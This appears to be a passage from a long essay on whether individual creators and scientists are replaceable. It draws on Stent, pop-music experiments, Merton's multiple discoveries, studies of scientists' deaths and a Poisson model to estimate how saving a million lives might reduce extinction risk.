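People who say that only Shakespeare could have written *Timon of Athens* might mean its exact words. But the paper that Watson and Crick published in *Nature* in 1953 is unique in that sense too, since nobody else would have written precisely those sentences. They might mean the story of Timon, a generous man who comes to hate everybody, but Shakespeare took it from a collection that William Painter had published forty years earlier, and Painter took it from Plutarch and Lucian. A better answer is that they mean the play's insight into how people respond when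 life injures them. Stent replies that another dramatist might have conveyed it through a different plot, as Shakespeare himself did in *King Lear*. He suggests that nobody seems to have done so since because Shakespeare already had, just as nobody has discovered the structure of DNA since 1953.

An admirer of Shakespeare can still say that nobody else would have done it so exquisitely. Stent makes the same claim for Watson and Crick. He knew the people who were trying to find the structure of DNA, and he believed that without those two it would have emerged slowly, over many months or years. One researcher might have seen that the molecule is a helix with two strands, and another that hydrogen bonds hold the strands together. Others would have worked out which chemical units pair up across the strands and how the molecule copies itself. Meanwhile, several more would have confused everybody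 by publishing wrong structures. Stent quotes Medawar, who thought the great thing about the discovery was its completeness. If it had come out in pieces, Medawar wrote, it would still have been a great episode in biology, but "not in the grand romantic manner".

In *The creative element*, the science writer Bernard Dixon (1973) accepts that scientists need imagination and that artists build on tradition, but he objects that Stent fails to separate the content of a discovery from how someone made it. However personal the process, the result describes part of the natural world as it really is. Dixon points out that nobody reads Newton's *Principia* today to learn about the motion of the planets, though people still read centuries-old literature for its insight into human life.

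Stent had already noticed and explained this difference. A scientific discovery can be paraphrased without losing its essence. Any competent scientist can now write that DNA is a double-stranded helix whose strands complement each other, and that sentence gives the essence of what Watson and Crick found. But a one-sentence summary of *Timon* is only a platitude. Restating the play without losing its quality would take a genius equal to Shakespeare, and the result would be a great play in its own right. Stent thinks *King Lear* is such a restatement.

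This concession matters a great deal for replacement. If other people can restate a discovery without losing anything important, they can also supply it in pieces, and it doesn't matter much whether the pieces arrive in the grand romantic manner. A great play can't be supplied in pieces this way, so Chargaff's contrast is mostly right about replacement, at least for works.

*King Lear* is also an awkward example of a substitute, because Shakespeare wrote it. If he had died as a child, both plays would be missing. Stent asks how anyone could be sure that no other dramatist would have had the same insights. That is a good question, but it is just as fair to ask how he knows that someone would have. He is applying the replaceability reply to literature, and it is still a prediction about what other people would have done if Shakespeare had not written the plays.

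### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the seventeenth century without Shakespeare, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds reran a small piece of cultural history using pop songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they had never heard of. Participants chose which songs to play, rated them from one star to five, and could then download them.

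Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned everyone in this second group to one of eight "worlds". Each world kept its own download counts, which started at zero, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. The researchers could then see how the same songs fared eight separate times with the same kind of audience.

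They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, people who could see the counts got a single column with the most popular songs at the top, so the choices of earlier participants were harder to ignore.

The researchers defined a song's quality as how much this audience liked it without influence from others, and measured it by the song's share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in a song's share across all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. For example, if a song had 10 percent of the downloads in one world and 2 percent in another, the difference for that pair would be 8 percentage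 points.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where popularity was more prominent. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

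This fits the idea that one work of art can fill another's role. Every world had hits, and when a song popular in one world did poorly in another, different songs took its place. People in each world had no way to know what they were missing. Salganik and colleagues add that the more strongly people influence each other, the more they appear to agree about what is good, so success seems predictable once it has happened. A listener who concludes that Beethoven's fame was inevitable may be wrong for the same reason.

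The experiment is less useful for judging what listeners would lose. All 48 songs were available in every world, so the results show how songs gain and lose popularity, not what happens when the best song never exists. Downloads by teenagers are also a poor guide to which music people will love for two centuries. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have critics, advertising and far more songs. They expect social influence to be much stronger there, which would make a song's success depend even more on chance.

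Over a longer period, the best work may regain its popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, some of whom saw the popularity rankings in reverse order. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs tended to recover. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt) describes how this could happen. Some people resist the crowd and choose what is best, which gives others a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. If music works like this, Beethoven's reputation after two hundred years is some evidence that he was better than whoever would have taken his place. Without him, listeners would still have had a favourite composer, but probably a slightly worse one.

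### Why nobody has replaced Beethoven since

If the role is open to anyone, one might expect somebody to have taken it by now. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raises a similar question about music in *Where's Today's Beethoven?*. If Beethoven was the greatest musician of all time, why has nobody surpassed him since? The world now has many more people, a larger share of them have enough food and education to become musicians, and anybody with a computer can produce music.

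Karnofsky compiled data on the artists and scientists whom critics admire most. From 1400 to 1950, the number of acclaimed figures in art, literature and music generally rose. The number per capita stayed roughly level, apart from a somewhat better period between about 1450 and 1650. A decline appears only when he divides by what he calls the effective population, the number of people educated and healthy enough to have a realistic chance of producing great work. He warns that this number is very hard to estimate. The comparison is also hard to continue past 1950, because he could find no credible ranking that includes both older artists such as Beethoven and recent ones such as Kanye West.

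Karnofsky considers three explanations. The "golden age" hypothesis is that past societies were better at producing great artists. The "bad taste" hypothesis is that critics overrate the past. "Innovation as mining" is the view that ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. He thinks innovation as mining explains most of the pattern in both art and science, though in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"* he says he undersold the bad taste hypothesis.

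These explanations have different implications for a world in which Beethoven died young. If critics have bad taste, much of his standing is a matter of reputation, and another composer would have had it instead. If he lived in a golden age, his most likely substitutes were his contemporaries, and a world that lost too many of them might wait a long time for another substitute. If innovation is like mining, a later composer could have found the ideas he used, become famous, and left fewer for the next one. Karnofsky similarly concludes that an exact duplicate of Beethoven would be much less impressive today because Beethoven came first.

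Stent would have disliked this picture. He made fun of scientists who compare discovery to picking wild strawberries in a public park, where one person will find tomorrow the berries another misses today. Karnofsky admits that the mining hypothesis fits art less well than science. It probably works better for techniques than for finished pieces. Without Beethoven, someone else would eventually have put a choir into a symphony, but nobody would have written his Ninth.

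Karnofsky also gives evidence that one art form can take over the role of another. People with a talent for visual invention once became painters, and many of their successors may have gone into film or video games. Film and television now meet much of the demand that books used to meet. Beethoven's role also has more than one part. Karnofsky suggests that almost everyone can enjoy Beethoven, while devoted listeners who know the earlier music find his originality impressive. He thinks Beyoncé is better at giving most people enjoyment, and that some experimental composers are probably more impressive to specialists, though much less enjoyable. Listeners who had lost Beethoven could therefore have found what they wanted in the work of several different artists.

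The mining hypothesis supports the more-people argument but weakens the lost Beethoven objection. If innovation depends mainly on how many people are trying, then saving a million people should produce more of it. Karnofsky says that future innovation may depend more on factors such as population growth and artificial intelligence than on creative individuals. But if individuals matter so little, then the death of any one of them makes little difference to what humanity eventually finds. Someone who relies on Karnofsky to defend saving the million should not also insist that one of the million might have been irreplaceable without explaining why the search for a solution is different.

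### Value that no substitute supplies

Many people who love the Ninth Symphony will think this leaves out what matters. They can agree that without the symphony listeners would have found other music and been perfectly content, and still say the world would have been worse.

Listeners' contentment is little evidence that they have lost nothing. Before the 1840s, surgeons operated without ether. Their patients didn't miss it because they had no idea such a thing was possible, but they were still much worse off without it. Listeners who have never heard of Beethoven's Ninth may likewise have lost something they couldn't name. Whether they have depends on how good the alternatives are.

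A lover of the Ninth may go further and say that no alternative, however good, could make up for its loss. Friendship seems to work like this. If you had never met your closest friend, you would probably have become close to somebody else and wouldn't miss the friend you never had. Most people would deny that this makes their friends interchangeable. Stent's point about paraphrase supports a similar view of art. If a play loses its value when summarised, then its value lies in its particular arrangement of words, and another play can offer only a different value. Some of the music that other composers wrote because they had heard Beethoven would also have been lost.

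This view seems at least partly right, so Beethoven made some counterfactual difference. But it also applies to the music we don't have. Concert halls have limited evenings, and publishers have limited money. If Beethoven's success kept a lesser-known rival from being heard, or discouraged a young composer who felt unable to compete, the world may already lack works with a particular value of their own. One would have to weigh those works against the Ninth, but nobody can hear them to judge how good they would have been.

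The loss of any single work is also limited. If the Ninth had never existed, that would have been a real loss, but people would have gone on composing and listening. Most people who think the Ninth is irreplaceable would still not expect its absence to ruin music.

### From symphonies to solutions

A solution to an existential threat is easier to replace than a symphony in one respect, because it doesn't have to be any particular person's work. If the threat is an engineered disease, it doesn't matter who designs the vaccine. A different vaccine, a drug, or a better way to clean the air in buildings would serve equally well if it stopped the disease in time. Several people could also each supply part of the solution, as Stent imagined for DNA. The claim that nobody else would have written Beethoven's symphonies therefore does little to support the objection, since another solution could do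 the same job even if nobody else would have produced the original one.

In another respect, a solution to an existential threat is harder to replace than a symphony. Audiences choose from whatever music exists, so there is always a most popular symphony, even if it is worse than one that nobody wrote. A solution to an existential threat has to meet a fixed standard. If the best available vaccine fails to stop the disease, it doesn't help that it was better than all the others. Listeners who had never heard the Ninth would be content with other music, but after an extinction nobody would be left to be content with an alternative.

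Both sides therefore have to give up part of the comparison with Beethoven. The objector can't conclude that the world needed a person just because that person's work would have been unique. And even if somebody always takes the place of a lost composer, their opponent can't assume that somebody will always take the place of a lost finder. The world needs a particular finder only if nobody else would produce something good enough before the deadline, which may depend partly on how often scientists make the same discovery independently.

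Other people also have to be able to use a solution once it exists. Stent calls a discovery premature if nobody can connect it, by a series of simple logical steps, to what scientists already accept. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information. At a 1950 symposium celebrating fifty years of genetics, only one of the twenty essayists gave this more than a passing mention. Most geneticists took it seriously only after Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported a different experiment in 1952. Gregor Mendel discovered the gene in 1865, and others rediscovered it only 35 years later. If humanity had faced a threat in 1890 that only an understanding of heredity could avert, Mendel would already have done the necessary work, but it probably wouldn't have helped anyone.

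## Would another scientist have found it?

The best evidence for the replaceability reply comes from science, where two people often make the same discovery independently. If Charles Darwin had drowned on his voyage around the world, Alfred Russel Wallace would still have thought of natural selection. Sociologists call a discovery like this a multiple, and a discovery that only one person made a singleton. The reply works only if multiples are common and the second discoverer arrives soon after the first.

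### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently. As Kelly (2010) describes in *What Technology Wants*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for such cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six who said they had independently thought of the electric railway. They asked, wasn't the electric railway inevitable once there were railways and electric motors?

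The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 multiples for *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. He thought most singletons appear to be singletons because everyone else working towards a discovery stops once it is published, so we never learn that they would have made it too. The historian Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. Scientists worry a great deal about who will publish first, and they would have little reason to if nobody else were close.

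But the hypothesis seems hard to refute, because whenever someone points to a discovery made only once, Merton's defender can say that a rival would have made it later. Merton seems to have noticed this, since *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

A worse problem is that the lists leave out every discovery nobody made. Suppose that only one person would ever have found a certain drug, and that she died at the age of four. No historian will record the case, because there is no drug and no discoverer. A list of multiples therefore can't show how often someone else makes a discovery when the person who would have made it is lost.

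Merton recognised part of this problem in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He points out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He concludes that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has yet identified well.

It is also often unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. The Marquis de Jouffroy's steamboat of 1783 had paddle wheels, James Rumsey's of 1787 used a jet of water, and Robert Fulton's, which made steamboats a commercial success, came in 1807. Conservation of energy is another standard example of a multiple. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that its dozen or so discoverers had mostly found different pieces of the theory, which others only later recognised as parts of one idea.

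For an existential threat, this looseness weakens the replaceability reply less than it might seem to, because a replacement doesn't have to be an exact copy. A jet of water can replace a paddle wheel if it gets the boat across the river. But the replacement does have to work, and a historian can list several people as discoverers because they were all on the right track, even if only one of them had something usable.

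### Apples and blindfolded men

Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce almost the same pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 368 apples would be reached for by no one, 368 by one man, 184 by two, 61 by three, and 19 by four or more.

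This pattern is a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when it has many independent chances to happen, each unlikely to succeed. If we know the average, we can calculate the probability that it happens zero times, once, twice and so on. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined the counts of multiples more closely in 1978 and found that a Poisson distribution fitted them well, with an average of around one discoverer for each possible discovery.

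This weakens the replaceability reply. Of Price's 1,000 apples, 632 are picked, but 368 of those, or 58 percent, attract only one man. If he had stayed at home, nobody would have picked his apple. When the average is one man per apple, singletons outnumber multiples, though Merton thought of singletons as exceptions. The other 368 apples are possible discoveries that nobody makes, even though they are no harder than the rest.

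Nobody has counted these missing discoveries or the singletons. Both numbers are estimates, made by fitting a curve to the multiples and extending it. The men in the story also reach only once and all at the same time, while scientists keep searching for years and can turn to whatever is left. Somebody else might therefore pick a missed apple in the next decade. So the model gives a reason to doubt that another scientist would always have made the same discovery soon after, but we can't use it to estimate how many discoveries would have been lost for good.

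Price's model fits poorly for discoveries with many discoverers. It predicts fewer than one multiple with six or more discoverers, but Merton had eleven. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess in four collections: Merton's list, 1,434 multiples gathered by Simonton, 880 from a database of proteins and 624 from citation records. In each collection, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. A likely explanation is that many scientists work on some problems and hardly any work on others. If so, the popular problems raise the average, and the rest have fewer substitutes than it suggests.

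Li and his co-authors conclude, more optimistically, that breakthroughs are rare but inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They searched citation records for papers that had displaced an earlier one, so that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old. Two papers that displaced the same predecessor could count as multiples, or versions of one breakthrough. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who reformulated Kurt Gödel's results in different ways in the 1930s, are a convincing pair. The pairing of Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling is less convincing, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements and might not have found the structure first if she had died in 1950.

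The measure of displacement is also fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a case where one missing citation moves a paper from the bottom of the scale to the top. It also shows that the measure can miss a multiple when one of the papers reporting it cites another, so Li and his co-authors may have missed some. But finding more multiples wouldn't settle the matter, because a long tail only shows how many discoverers the multiples had, and we would still need to know how many breakthroughs had only one.

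### How often a rival gets there first

Famous discoveries are a poor sample of what scientists do. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies of ordinary research, where independent discoveries of the same result are much rarer. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Sixty-three percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, scientists are beaten on about 2.5 percent of projects. That rate is consistent with the 63 percent, because someone who completes forty projects has a 64 percent chance of being beaten at least once.

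Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data for structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and it normally stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had done the same work without knowing about each other. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017, although Hill and Stein counted closely related proteins as the same.

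For those proteins, the replaceability reply is almost exactly right. Without the first team, the second would have published a similar structure soon afterwards. For the other 97 percent, we know only that nobody else was about to finish. Another team might have started the following year.

Clancy estimates how long it might take for somebody else to publish an abandoned idea. If the chance is 2 to 3 percent each year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. If the 2 to 3 percent instead covers a whole two-year project, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. Patents suggest an even lower rate of duplication. From 1998 to 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first and granted roughly 6.3 million applications, which is about one dispute for every 4,700 successful applications.

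On these figures, nobody else would have produced most research for decades. But most research is unimportant, and scientists compete harder for the results they expect to matter. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests, as an illustration, that if an important idea had a 10 percent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody found it within twenty years would fall to 12 percent. He concludes that the major advances in science are robust to the loss of individual scientists, even though the minor ones are not.

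Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, agrees about the trunk. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more inventors at nearly the same time. Like the older lists, these surveys can't include a technology that nobody invented, but they are still the strongest evidence for the replaceability reply. If people can see that a disease might kill everyone, a way to stop it will seem about as important as any discovery could, and a great many scientists will look for it.

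Clancy thinks the weak point is an idea whose importance nobody expected. Few people are looking for it, so if one of them gives up or dies, another may not come along for a very long time. In 1960, research on how microbes survive in hot springs had no obvious connection with medicine, but an enzyme from one such microbe later became essential to common tests for viruses. A solution to an existential threat might depend on something equally obscure, even if thousands of people are working on the threat.

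### Discoveries that stayed hidden

Merton's idea that publication stops other scientists before they can make the same discovery is hard to test, because scientists can't forget what they have read. The best evidence comes from discoveries that other people never heard about. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many of his findings unpublished, and Merton noted that others made them again. Cavendish had worked out by 1781 how electric current depends on voltage, and Georg Ohm published the same law 46 years later, in 1827. In the early 1770s Cavendish had also shown how electric force weakens with distance, which Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published about 12 years later, in 1785.

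The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a less comforting example. In 1976, 56 years after his death, George Andrews came across a manuscript in a Cambridge library that Ramanujan had written in the last year of his life. It contained more than 600 formulas and almost no proofs, and many of the formulas were still new to mathematicians. Few people had studied formulas like these since 1920, whereas electricity was one of the busiest subjects in science when Ohm and Coulomb were working.

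The First World War also kept whole communities of scientists apart, delaying the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, which found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike until the war ended. If most discoveries were bound to come, we might expect the two sides' work to have stayed similar. But this evidence is about the average paper, and the two sides may still have found the same important things.

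The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. They describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose students included Vladimir Arnold. Americans did far less in Kolmogorov and Arnold's areas than you would expect from the size of American mathematics. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might be able to help, and nobody could, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

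On the other hand, the total output of American mathematics and its citations changed little when Soviet ideas arrived. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or Americans had found their own versions. In the early 1970s, for example, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently proved what is now one of the central theorems of computer science.

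### When a scientist dies

Research on what happens to a field after a scientist's death comes closer to the question in the dispute. *Superstar Extinction*, by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010), compares the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. The fall was largest among those whose research was closest to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas that their other colleagues couldn't replace.

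This shows that people near a star are worse off after the star dies, but somebody further away might have taken over the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole areas of research. They used the similarity between papers to map the small fields around 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared these with the fields of stars who had not died.

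After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the field. Everyone else published about 8 percent more, and these outsiders were so much more numerous that the total didn't fall. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. They drew on different earlier research, and most of their authors had not been the star's rivals within the field. Azoulay and his co-authors think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive, especially when the leader's allies have a lot of influence over the field.

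If so, a star can delay other people's discoveries as well as make new ones, and the net effect of a great scientist's last years could even be negative. The study is good evidence that others can keep a field productive without its star, but not that they make the discoveries the star would have made. The newcomers took the field in other directions, so if the star had been two years away from a vaccine, excellent papers on something else would not have replaced it. Some of the newcomers may also have left other fields, which would then have lost their work.

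Inventors seem harder to replace for the people who worked with them. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, one of the "lost Einsteins" economists, used American tax and patent records to match about 4,700 inventors who died before 60 with similar inventors who survived. Eight years after a death, the dead inventor's former partners earned 4 percent less than the survivors' partners and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect was strongest in close teams and was larger the longer people had worked together.

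Even after eight years, close partners don't easily find a substitute. But a firm on the other side of the country may have patented what the team would have invented, and the surviving partners' records wouldn't show it. None of these studies takes a particular lost discovery and checks whether someone else eventually made it. They also begin with people who had already succeeded, so they can't measure what is lost when a child dies of malaria, before having any co-authors to study.

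### Mendel's thirty-four years

Gregor Mendel, a friar in what is now the Czech city of Brno, spent eight years growing and crossing pea plants. When he crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled ones, all the offspring had round seeds. Wrinkled seeds came back in the next generation, in which he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, about three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that a plant has two units of heredity for each trait, one from each parent, and that the unit for round seeds hides the unit for wrinkled ones. A quarter of the second generation inherits two units for wrinkled seeds and none for round, so the wrinkled trait shows.

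Mendel published his results in 1866, and biologists ignored them. In the spring of 1900, three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar results. The case gives some support to both the replaceability reply, because other scientists found similar results, and the lost Beethoven objection, because they did so 34 years later.

If the chance of a second discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the rate Clancy infers for ordinary research, the chance that none comes within 34 years is between 36 and 50 percent, so a gap of this length wouldn't be surprising. But a steady 3 percent would almost never produce three discoverers in one spring. The chance must have been very low for most of the period and then risen sharply. By 1900 biologists had seen chromosomes separate when cells divide, and several botanists were crossing plants and counting the offspring. The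 wait for a discovery like this depends more on how far the surrounding science has progressed than on how many people are alive.

The mathematics of branching processes, which gives the probability that a family name or a nuclear chain reaction will die out, was also discovered several times. According to a table in *Re-inventing Willis*, Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot worked it out in the 1840s, Francis Galton and Henry Watson in the 1870s, and Ronald Fisher in 1922. Other people found it repeatedly over the next 25 years. The first rediscovery took about three decades, but by the 1940s there was a new one every few years.

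The three botanists may not have worked fully independently of Mendel. De Vries and Correns had read his paper before they published, and historians disagree about how much it helped them understand their own results. Some doubt that Tschermak understood the ratio at all. If Mendel had never lived, genetics might have started a few years after 1900.

Without Mendel, genetics probably wouldn't have started much later than 1900. Hardly anyone used his paper before then, so biology would have gone on in much the same way if he had died young, even though nobody else made his discovery for 34 years. His early death would have set biology back by those 34 years only if biologists in 1866 had been ready to build on what he found, and they would also have been the people most likely to find it without him. The longest gaps between discoverers may therefore overstate what the world loses when the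 first one dies, because when a discovery is far ahead of its time, few people are ready to use it and few others are close to making it.

Merton adds that a second discovery can be useful even when the first is already in print. A finding can get lost among everything else scientists publish, and others are more likely to hear of it if several people announce it. Mendel's work on heredity, for example, drew little attention until three botanists reported similar results in the spring of 1900.

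### Where substitutes are scarce

Merton is usually remembered for saying that discoveries are inevitable, but he also warned governments not to rely on that inevitability. In the 1960s, officials thought it wasteful to pay several teams to work on the same problem and wanted to stop. Merton replied that nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If a funder cuts the number to one or two, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". He accepted that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems, but not for basic ones.

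Merton thought the same way about genius. Other scientists also made at least 32 of the discoveries made by Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, so he was replaceable in each of them. But it took thirty scientists to make those discoveries, and some of them were great physicists too. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many less gifted people. A large field may have enough of these people to replace a Kelvin, but a small field may not.

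The size of the field may be the best guide to which side is right about a particular threat. When thousands of laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the death of one researcher rarely matters much. Before the 1980s, only a handful of astronomers searched systematically for asteroids that might hit the Earth. If two or three of them had died, the search might have stopped for years.

Accidental discoveries are harder to judge. Lemley says that true singletons often come from a mistake or luck in the laboratory, and adding more researchers doesn't guarantee that anyone will have the same accident. Penicillin is the famous example. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria on one of his dishes. But a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, had described a similar effect in 1897, and almost nobody had paid attention. More than ten years then passed before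 a team at Oxford turned Fleming's discovery into a medicine.

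## The prediction in the objection, with numbers

When people say that "anyone could find it", they might mean any of three things:

- There is a solution, and a person could discover it.
- Any person might turn out to be the finder, so we can't rule anybody out in advance.
- Someone or other will find the solution before the deadline.

Even if anyone might find a solution, it is possible that nobody will find it in time. Around 1637 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and that the same goes for all higher powers. Professors and amateurs spent centuries looking for a proof, and nobody knew which of them might succeed. Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994. If humanity had needed the proof by 1900, everybody would have failed, even though a proof existed and, for all anyone knew, the next amateur might find it.

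People who would save the million usually mean that any of the million might find the solution. Their opponents usually mean that somebody will find it. Neither claim implies the other. Anyone with a ticket could win the lottery, but in some weeks nobody does. Somebody will win the next men's final at Wimbledon, though very few people could.

Even the claim that somebody will succeed isn't quite enough for the replaceability reply. If the only person who would find the solution is one of the million, somebody will succeed if they live, but nobody else would succeed in their place.

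### Two forecasts

Suppose a girl dies of malaria at age four, and someone says that humanity lost its only chance of surviving an engineered disease. This person is predicting both that the girl would have found a way to stop the disease in time and that nobody else would. Someone who gives the replaceability reply has to deny only the second prediction.

The person who gives the reply has to be much more certain than the objector, even though the objection depends on two forecasts, which are less likely to be right together than either is alone. If the person replying is 90 percent sure that somebody else would succeed, that leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, which is enormous in a dispute about one chance in a million. But the objector can't claim the whole 10 percent, because they have to multiply it by the chance that this particular girl would have succeeded, which is tiny for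 a child we know nothing about.

Each forecast also makes the other less likely. If the problem is so easy that a child picked at random has a fair chance of solving it, many other people could probably solve it too. If it is so hard that nobody else would solve it, the girl would probably have failed as well. The objection is most moving when we imagine a problem that only one person could solve. Such problems may exist, but we can't assume that ours is one of them.

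So neither side wins by default, and the dispute turns on how likely each forecast is.

### Counting the finders

A simple model puts the two forecasts into one formula. Let *W* be the number of people in the world and *M* the number of finders we should expect among them. A finder counts even if another would publish first. If *M* is 3, the actual number might still be none or seven. *M* can be less than one. *M* depends on how hard the problem is and how long people have to work on it.

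Assume for now that everyone has the same small chance, *M*/*W*, of being a finder, and that one person's success tells us nothing about anybody else's. The chance that all *W* people fail is (1 − *M*/*W*)^*W*. When *W* is in the billions, this is almost exactly e^(−*M*), where e is about 2.718. The same reasoning gives the chance of a single finder:

- Chance of at least one finder = 1 − e^(−*M*)
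- Chance of exactly one finder = *M* × e^(−*M*)

This is the Poisson distribution again, which Price and Simonton compared with Merton's list of multiples.

Suppose that *n* of these people die. The expected number of finders falls to *M* × (1 − *n*/*W*), and the chance that everyone fails rises from e^(−*M*) to e^(−*M*(1 − *n*/*W*)). If *n* is a small fraction of *W*, the rise is about (*n*/*W*) × *M* × e^(−*M*). This is because saving the *n* people makes a difference only if the world has at least one finder and all of its finders are in this group. In practice, that means there is exactly one finder, with probability *M* × e^(−*M*), and she is one of the *n*, with probability *n*/*W*.

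The last factor, *s*, is the chance that the threat is real and that surviving it depends on an insight somebody could find. A nuclear war that governments already know how to avoid would not count towards *s*. Saving *n* people then reduces extinction risk by *s* × (*n*/*W*) × *M* × e^(−*M*).

A million people are one in 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion. If *s* is 10 percent, saving them lowers the risk by 12.2 × *M* × e^(−*M*) in a million. The table gives the result for four values of *M*. The last column assumes the people saved are 100 times less likely than average to be finders.

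| Expected finders (*M*) | Chance of at least one | Chance of exactly one | Cut in risk, average million | Cut in risk, 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 1.1 in a million | 0.011 in a million |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 4.5 in a million | 0.045 in a million |
| 3 | 95% | 15% | 1.8 in a million | 0.018 in a million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.045% | 0.0055 in a million | 0.000055 in a million |

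The rival option cuts the risk by one in a million, and saving the million needs to achieve at least seven-eighths of that to match it. With average people, it does so whenever *M* is between about 0.08 and 4. An *M* of 4 corresponds to a 98 percent chance that somebody succeeds, so a person who relies on the replaceability reply has to be more than 98 percent sure that somebody will. If they are only 90 percent sure, *M* is 2.3, and saving the million would lower the risk by 2.8 in a million. If the chance that anyone succeeds is below about 7 percent, the problem is so nearly hopeless that a million more people hardly help.

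The gain is largest when *M* is exactly 1. If *M* is lower, the million probably don't include anyone who could find the solution, and if it is higher, the world probably has someone else who could. Simonton's estimate for possible discoveries in general was also about one, the best value for the objector. But a threat with thousands of scientists working on it is probably not like the average possible discovery, in which case *M* would be higher.

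With ten expected finders, the objection has almost no force, but the reason should trouble the other side too. The chance that this threat destroys humanity, *s* × e^(−*M*), is now only 4.5 in a million, so there is hardly any risk left to remove. Anyone this confident that others will find the solution has little reason to spend money looking for it. They would do better to spend it on a threat that can be reduced without a discovery.

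For people who die of malaria, the last column matters more than any of this. Even when *M* is 1, the people saved have to be at least a fifth as likely as average to be finders. In some poor countries, a person is about a fortieth as likely as average to be a researcher. If that is a fair guide to who could be a finder, saving a million people there would lower the risk by at most 0.1 in a million. The guess about *s* matters just as much, because the results are proportional to it. If *s* is below 2 percent, saving a million average people falls short whatever *M* is.

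The estimate for an average million is lower than the 14 in a million that came from counting researchers, because in that count 10 percent was the risk that remained after everyone had done their best. In this estimate, 10 percent is the risk before we count anyone's success, and the finders then remove much of it.

### Average and marginal contributions

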